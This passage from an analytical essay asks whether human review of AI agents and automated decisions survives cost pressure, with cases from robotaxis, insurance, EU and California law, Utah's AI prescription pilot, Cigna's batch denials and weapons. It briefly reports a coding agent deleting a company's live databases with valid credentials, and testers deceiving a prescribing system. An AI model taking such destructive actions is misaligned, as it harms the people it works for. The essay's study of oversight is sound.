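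Much of this comes from the assumptions. The model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that people do less routine work as agents improve. These assumptions lead almost directly to a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check. The decision to verify also doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so the model has no reliability threshold. It counts only verified agent work as productive, even though an agent that gets 1,999 of 2,000 payments right is useful without review.

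Several findings would count against the model. Better tools might cut the time it takes to check agents' work as fast as the agents speed up, without missing a larger share of errors. People who have supervised agents for years might spot errors as well as people who did the work by hand. Or companies might check just as carefully when they bear little of the loss. Researchers could test this last possibility by following companies through a change in liability law. Evidence from the software company that He and colleagues studied is mixed. Its output outgrew its reviewers, as the model predicts, but developers did not reverse a larger share of changes. Faults that take years to appear would not have led to reversals yet.

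### Robotaxis and social media

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They accept that races to the bottom on safety have been common, for example in steamboats, mining and meatpacking. They blame these races on companies' ability to pass the cost of poor safety to others, and say the races end once regulation makes companies bear it. Their optimism therefore depends on companies already bearing nearly all the cost of their errors (*k* close to 1), or on regulators making them bear more of it.

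Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety was a cause of commercial success, not just correlated with it. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence, and in 2025 it was about to shut down. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was also aggressive, but it was too early to tell how much this would hurt the company.

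Waymo was still well ahead in late 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. By Waymo's own figures, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, although Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles there.

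Tesla is catching up with Waymo in some places. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo robotaxis in the Texas register on 11 November. Tesla had registered only 739 a month earlier, but registered cars are not necessarily in service. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo drove seven times as many nationally.

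The comparison is weak evidence that safety causes success. It covers four companies that also differed in money, technology and starting date, and better technology could have made Waymo both safer and more successful. The clearest causal link is the loss of Cruise's licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a big part of why it fell behind. A regulator penalised Cruise for poor safety, so the case supports their argument for regulation better than their faith in markets. The comparison also measures success by rides, which do not show whether a business is profitable.

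The comparison also doesn't show that competition rewards human review. Waymo grew into a large service after removing its safety drivers. According to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, all of Tesla's robotaxis in California still have safety drivers, so Tesla has to pay a person to sit in each car. The market seems to have rewarded the company that became safe enough to operate without review. That fits premise 6, but it isn't an example of losing control.

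Tesla's crash record will be a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the market punishes poor safety. If Tesla won a large share of the market while its cars crashed far more often than Waymo's, that would be a serious counterexample. If its cars proved about as safe as Waymo's, its growth would be little evidence either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where market forces have arguably failed. If a teenager becomes depressed after years of using several apps, nobody can say how much each app's recommendation algorithm contributed, whereas when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the company is easy to identify and its reputation suffers at once. Competition from TikTok also pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

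The same agent could cause some harms that are easy to trace and others that are hard to notice. A payment to the wrong account is easy to trace because the bank's records show who sent the money and when. If the agent also chose suppliers and slightly favoured those with well-designed websites, a better supplier might lose business for years without finding out why. Market forces give the company using the agent a reason to fix payment errors but very little reason to fix the bias.

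The two sides also disagree about competition between countries. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, each country cares about its lead over its rivals, and safety work slows progress, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear reason for such a race in deploying civilian AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. A country does bear more of the loss from an accident than any one company within it, though this is less true when agents act across borders over the internet.

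### Liability and contracts

Liability raises *k* by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but only if the victims discover it and make a claim. Suppose the law makes the payment service refund the full $500, but only one customer in ten notices the error and claims. The service then pays an average of $50 per error, so *k* is still 0.1. To give it the right incentive, the law would have to make it pay $5,000 for each successful claim.

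Some claims over AI errors are easier to prove than others. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. That claim was easier because the passenger knew what the chatbot had told him and who ran it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a harder case, in which Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. It alleges that Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers cancelled their contracts as a result. Wolf River must show that the summaries caused its losses, which is much harder than showing what a chatbot promised.

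Contracts can divide the loss in advance. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent limits its liability to a year's fees of $20,000. It would then bear at most 2 per cent of a $1 million error, even though it decides which approval steps are on by default. A large customer could demand a higher limit or the right to audit the vendor's tests, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms. Catalini and colleagues expect vendors eventually to compete by selling guaranteed results, in which case the invoice agent's vendor would pay for an incorrect payment. This would favour vendors with enough money to cover the losses and good enough records to predict how often they will occur.

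### What insurers have done

Insurance can either restore the incentive to review or remove it. Suppose the payment service must bear the whole loss and insures against it. At a 5 per cent error rate, the insurer can expect to pay $25 per payment without review and $5 with it. If premiums reflect that difference, the service will spend $3 on review to save $20. If the insurer charges the same either way, the service has no financial reason to review. To price the difference, the insurer has to find out how well its customers check their agents.

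Some insurers try to assess the risk of AI errors before covering them. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests AI models for weaknesses, assesses the customer's risk management, and refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* says that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how frequently a system fails, so buying a policy amounts to a form of audit.

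In January 2027, the insurer Cowbell is due to introduce a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it covers agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, and it can pay for misdirected transactions. This helps the victims of such errors, but if the premium doesn't depend on how well a business's approval process works, the business will have less reason to make it work well.

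Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from the technology, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AI Central reports that AIG had no immediate plans to do so.

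The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk still falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many of these policies should pay, for example when a hiring tool discriminates. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they do.

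An insurance exclusion makes errors more expensive for a company that can afford to pay for them, so it may encourage review. If the company can't pay, the exclusion leaves the victims with nothing. A company may also be unaware that it lacks cover. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber insurance usually assumes an intruder, whereas this agent used valid credentials. Even a policy that covers AI may pay only $500,000 of a $5 million limit for such a claim.

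Insurers struggle most with the largest risks. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Munich Re's policy for model errors pays at most $50 million. The biggest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, according to the head of the insurer Testudo, but nobody sells it. Insurance therefore works best for routine errors that companies can already measure, and does much less to make anyone pay for a rare disaster.

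### Laws that require a person

A law can also require human review regardless of cost. If the law binds every competitor, a company that keeps review no longer loses business to one that drops it, at least within the same jurisdiction.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators have said that a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the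 EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest.

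California's law on dismissals takes effect in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate or can't corroborate it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied.

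The law is weaker than earlier versions. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 also covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An earlier draft of SB 947 required an independent investigation whenever a system had assisted the decision, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under the final law, the reviewer may rely on the same data as the system. If software flags a warehouse worker as slow, a manager might corroborate this using the same recorded times, without checking whether the scanner was broken. The law also does not define "primarily relies", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

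The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a careful investigation costs an employer $180 and the state detects one violation in ten. The expected penalty for skipping it is then only $50. The law also allows plaintiffs to seek punitive damages and legal fees, which may deter employers more.

### Whether the required person can help

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight of them can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the presence of a person makes a flawed system seem acceptable, and that officials and vendors can blame that person when it fails. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight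 works, and then to obtain public approval, before using the algorithm.

The low catch rates in Anthropic's experiment support his concern. California's law could make the problem worse in one respect, because a dismissed worker receives a notice that a person corroborated the decision, even if that person did so carelessly. Article 14 at least mentions the danger of over-reliance, but the vigilance research suggests that telling reviewers to be careful may achieve little.

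One reply is that good design can make oversight work much better, as clearer approval requests did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. This is a reason to keep human oversight, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because an employer can comply with a law that requires only a reviewer while giving that reviewer poor information.

Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes other roles, such as taking responsibility, giving reasons and treating the affected person with dignity. A worker who loses her job may reasonably want someone to explain the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Requiring human review also slows an employer that would otherwise dismiss hundreds of people at once. These benefits are real, but they don't justify telling the worker that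 someone has checked the decision properly.

Repealing the requirement would let employers dismiss people by software alone, without producing the stronger safeguards Green wants. It would be better to make employers measure what share of the software's errors their reviewers catch, for example by planting cases in which its recommendation is wrong. SB 947 requires no such test, so an employer could have a person review every dismissal and never learn how many mistakes that person misses.

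## High-stakes and irreversible decisions

According to Premise 7, the pressure to remove review also applies to high-stakes decisions. People call a decision "high-stakes" for several reasons, and each affects the case for review differently.

| Feature | Example at the invoice company | Effect on review |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss | Sending $1 million to a fraudster | Review is worth its cost even when errors are very rare |
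| Irreversibility | Deleting the only copy of ten years' accounts | Delay becomes more valuable, because nobody can correct a mistake later |
| Rarity | Selling the warehouse | Nobody can measure the agent's error rate, but reviewing every case costs little |
| Speed | Cutting off a cyberattack that spreads in seconds | A person may answer too late |

A decision can be large, irreversible or important without being all three. A $1 million transfer between a company's own accounts is large, but the company can send the money back. Deleting an old newsletter may be irreversible and still not matter.

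### Large losses and scarce reviewers

Suppose one kind of mistake would cost the company $10 million, and checking each case takes a specialist a day and costs $1,000. The loss is 20,000 times that of an ordinary wrong payment, but the review costs 333 times as much. If the specialist catches 80 per cent of errors, review saves money when more than one case in 8,000 contains an error, compared with one in 133 for ordinary payments. A company that had to bear the loss itself would rarely drop such a review to save on wages.

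But even when a review is worth its cost, there may be nobody to do it. If the company had 5,000 of these cases a year, it would need more than 20 full-time specialists. If the region had only three, most cases would have to wait or go ahead without review.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. Building would destroy the wilderness permanently, while waiting would leave both options open. If people will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit because it lets them use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

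Suppose the invoice company's agent proposes to scrap the moulds for an old product. If nobody orders the product again, which has a 60 per cent chance, scrapping the moulds saves $100,000 in storage. If a customer does want it, which has a 40 per cent chance, the company loses $120,000. Scrapping the moulds today is worth $12,000 on average, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would approve it.

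If the customer will decide within a month, the company can pay $5,000 for another month's storage and scrap the moulds only if no order comes. Waiting is worth 0.6 × $100,000 − $5,000, or $55,000, which is $43,000 more than acting today. But if the company could replace the moulds for $10,000, it could scrap them now and buy new ones if the order came. That would be worth $56,000, or $1,000 more than waiting.

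The break-even rule counts delay as part of the cost of review, but some delay may be a benefit when an action is irreversible, because the company can learn something before acting. A manager who approves the action after ten seconds gains none of that benefit. A company can also get it without a reviewer, for instance by having software keep deleted files for 30 days. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument for delays and backups than for approval steps.

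Waiting can also do harm that nobody can undo, as when a patient runs out of medicine.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. The state agreed not to enforce some licensing rules during the pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

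The patient proves her identity and photographs her old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and the pilot excludes controlled substances.

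Some mistakes could still be serious. The list includes the blood thinner apixaban. Renewing it could kill a patient with internal bleeding, and withholding it could kill a patient who needs it to prevent a stroke.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces review in three stages:

| Patients | Review by doctors |
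|---|---|
| First 250 | They approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | They check every renewal afterwards |
| All later patients | They check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The state has since lengthened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now leaves that stage separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and only with the office's approval. With ten groups, doctors would approve 2,500 renewals in advance instead of 250.

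The change matters because 250 cases provide little evidence about rare errors. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2 per cent. If one renewal in 5,000 were seriously harmful, the chance of seeing at least one such case would be 5 per cent in the first 250 renewals and 39 per cent in 2,500.

### The pressure to remove the doctor

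Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, while a video visit with one of its doctors costs $39. If a doctor who earns $150 an hour spent two minutes on each renewal, the check would cost $5, more than the fee. With a $4 fee, the business would need to remove the doctor from most cases. If a harmful error cost $10,000 on average and doctors caught 80 per cent of them, review would break even at one harmful error in every 1,600 renewals. Neither 250 nor 2,500 error-free cases could show that the system's error rate was that low.

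Supporters of the pilot mostly emphasise the shortage of doctors. Doctronic wrote in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Dan Liljenquist, an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Without an AI renewal, some patients may therefore face a gap in treatment, so the value of waiting does not automatically favour human review.

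### Early results and objections

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

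At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals in every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would also question about 22 of those 65. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the sample was small. A doctor who had stopped reading closely would also have a high agreement rate. The State of Utah has begun an independent evaluation, and its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for ordinary cases, but less so for rare ones that most doctors would also miss in a quick review.

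The system referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and doctors judged 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Approving more would spare some patients a needless wait, but it might also let through dangerous cases that the system now refers to a doctor. The pilot has had far too few cases to distinguish the needless referrals from the necessary ones.

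The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when a user tried to deceive the system, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Doctors' organisations objected to the plan itself. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, which addressed the concern about current patients but not the objection to removing the doctor later. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that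 agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and opposed moving to automatic renewals without independent evidence.

Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to a July Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In August, doctors were still approving every renewal. The pilot's first term ended in October, and any extension requires a new decision by the state. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs, one of them flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

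Utah has meanwhile let AI systems make more decisions. In October Nolla Health began using AI to write first prescriptions for acne, limited to eight medicines applied to the skin. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check at least 10 per cent each month. These reviews cover fewer patients than Doctronic's, but the likely harm is red or peeling skin. The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter test for another renewal pilot, by Legion Health. The AI passes only if doctors agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

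The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Utah's choices so far mostly fit that policy. They also show that cost and scarcity can push a licensed medical decision towards delegation within a year or two of the technology becoming available. The pilot would be stronger evidence for premise 7 if the state stopped requiring a doctor's approval before it had enough cases to detect rare harms.

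### Doctors who signed without reading

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a review step at the American health insurer Cigna that had become a formality. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment and flagged any mismatch, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. The software followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence about modern AI.

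Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours. If doctors are paid $150 an hour, the cost would rise from $15,000 to $3.75 million.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple tool for checking common, low-cost procedures and helped the company pay doctors faster. It also said nobody had lost access to care, because the review took place after treatment. This is a fair point, since an insurer can reverse a denial and pay the bill. But a patient who has to pay an unexpected bill may skip the next test, and if that test would have found a disease, winning an appeal a year later would not undo the delay in diagnosis.

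Cigna's incentives were worse than those of the payment service that bore a tenth of its customers' losses. If Cigna wrongly denied a $300 claim, it saved $300 unless the patient appealed and won. If one patient in 20 did, Cigna would still keep $285 on average. Careful review would then cost it money at any error rate, unless lawsuits, regulators or lost customers made wrong denials expensive.

Patients filed a proposed class action in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let some of their claims proceed. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may make that decision. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 addresses the problem at Cigna more directly, by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.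 Neither law requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers catch.

The Cigna case supports the claim that cost can make human review meaningless in medicine. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes decisions, because most of the individual claims were small and the stakes came from how many there were.

### Nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year states that, as a matter of American policy, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. Congress could change that policy with another law.

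No government would automate nuclear launch decisions to save on wages. The pay of everyone involved in a launch is trivial compared with the cost of a mistaken nuclear war, so under the break-even rule they would stay, however low an error rate the automated system could be shown to have.

When people take time to review a warning of nuclear attack, they risk losing the chance to respond. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. After officers had detected the launch and briefed the president, he might have only a few minutes to fire land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them.

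Waiting is also unusually valuable because most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, while real attacks occur once every 1,000 years. Then about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is not certain that he alone prevented a war.

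Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting only if waiting leaves both choices open. Missile submarines at sea help keep retaliation possible, because an attacker would struggle to destroy them. A country that can retaliate an hour later has much less reason to launch within minutes, or to let a machine do so. Governments can therefore reduce the pressure to decide quickly by changing their weapons instead of automating the decision.

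The Soviet Union feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for retaliation, but built one that left the last step to officers in a bunker. Their choice is evidence that even extreme time pressure need not remove people from the decision altogether.

AI could still influence the decision without making it. If a model combined the sensor data and gave a 98 per cent probability of an attack, the president would have little time to question it. Even with a promise that a person will decide, he could depend on the machine as much as Cigna's doctors depended on their software. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, committing to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

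### Weapons that select targets

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target.

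An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond, so navies have for decades used guns that can track and fire automatically once the crew switches them on. People decide when and where to activate the gun but do not approve each shot. Delegation within these narrow limits is easier to accept at sea, where few civilians are likely to be in the line of fire.

Lost communications also encourage armies to give drones more autonomy. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. In many of these systems, a pilot still picks the target and the drone just keeps following it after losing the signal. But once a drone can fly without a link, an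 army has an obvious reason to let it look for another target if the first has gone. The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive barred semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets after losing contact.

Military users gain far more from removing the human step than a company processing invoices does, and their mistakes often harm people who had no say in the decision. This is probably the clearest case of human approval being removed despite high stakes, though the pressure to remove it comes mainly from the need for speed and from signal jamming, not from labour costs.

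### When cost pressure reaches high stakes

Labour costs matter most when there are many decisions. If each review costs $5, reviewing 20 decisions a year costs $100 and reviewing ten million costs $50 million, even if the possible loss per decision is the same. Cigna had this volume of decisions, and prescription renewals would reach it if Utah's pilot spread to other states.

The pressure to cut costs is also stronger where harm is hard to trace to its cause, as with social media. If a patient with heart disease dies three months after an unsuitable prescription is renewed, her family may never connect the two events. The doctor's check is then easy to remove, because the harm it prevents is hard to see.

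A shortage of experts can have the same effect even if everyone agrees review is worthwhile. Utah cannot quickly train enough doctors to replace those who retire, whereas the US government can always find another officer for a missile base.

Cost pressure has had little effect where decisions are few, there are enough people to make them, and the loss would be undeniable. Nuclear launch is the extreme example. Premise 7 is therefore right about some high-stakes decisions, mainly those that organisations make in large numbers. However, it is wrong to equate time pressure with cost pressure, because cheaper reviewers would help an insurer but would not give a president or a ship's crew more time.

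### Small actions that add up

Each of these cases involves a single decision that someone could, in principle, recognise as dangerous. But some irreversible results come from many actions that are each harmless and easy to reverse.

Suppose the invoice company buys $30,000 of metal castings a week from a small foundry, which needs at least $10,000 a week of those orders to stay open. The company lets its agent choose suppliers. Each week, the agent moves another $1,000 of weekly orders to a rival that charges 5 per cent less. After 20 weeks, the company has saved $10,500 and the foundry has just enough orders to stay open. When the agent moves another $1,000 the following week, the foundry closes. It was the only maker of one essential part, so the company has to spend $300,000 to have another firm make it.

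A rule that sent only irreversible actions to a person would have missed this. The company could have reversed any of the first 20 moves by placing the next order with the foundry. The twenty-first move looked like the others, and an order for $1,000 would rank low on any reasonable risk score. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible has the same limitation, because it is based on judging each action separately.

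Having a person approve every order might not have helped either. A clerk who saw the orders one at a time would have approved them all, since each saved $50 a week and she had no reason to think about the foundry's finances. The company would have done better to set a limit on the total change. For example, it could have required a manager's approval whenever purchases from any supplier fell by a quarter from the last approved level. The agent would have reached that limit in the eighth week, while the foundry still had $22,000 of weekly orders. This takes one review instead of 21, but someone has to know in advance which totals to watch.

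The company's own limit would fail if the harm came from several companies at once. If three customers each bought $10,000 of castings a week and each moved $2,400 elsewhere, none would reach a 25 per cent limit. But the foundry would lose $7,200 a week, which could close it if its costs were higher. Only someone who could see all three sets of orders, such as the foundry, would notice the combined loss. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies, in which many organisations make changes that none of them can see in full.

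A company can lose the ability to review its invoices through a series of steps that are each easy to reverse. If it stops requiring human approval for payments under $100, it can easily restore that approval a month later. It can do the same after raising the limit to $500, and then to $5,000. But it loses that option once the clerks who knew the suppliers have left. The company could guard against this by returning to full review for one week each year, which would show whether its staff can still do the work.
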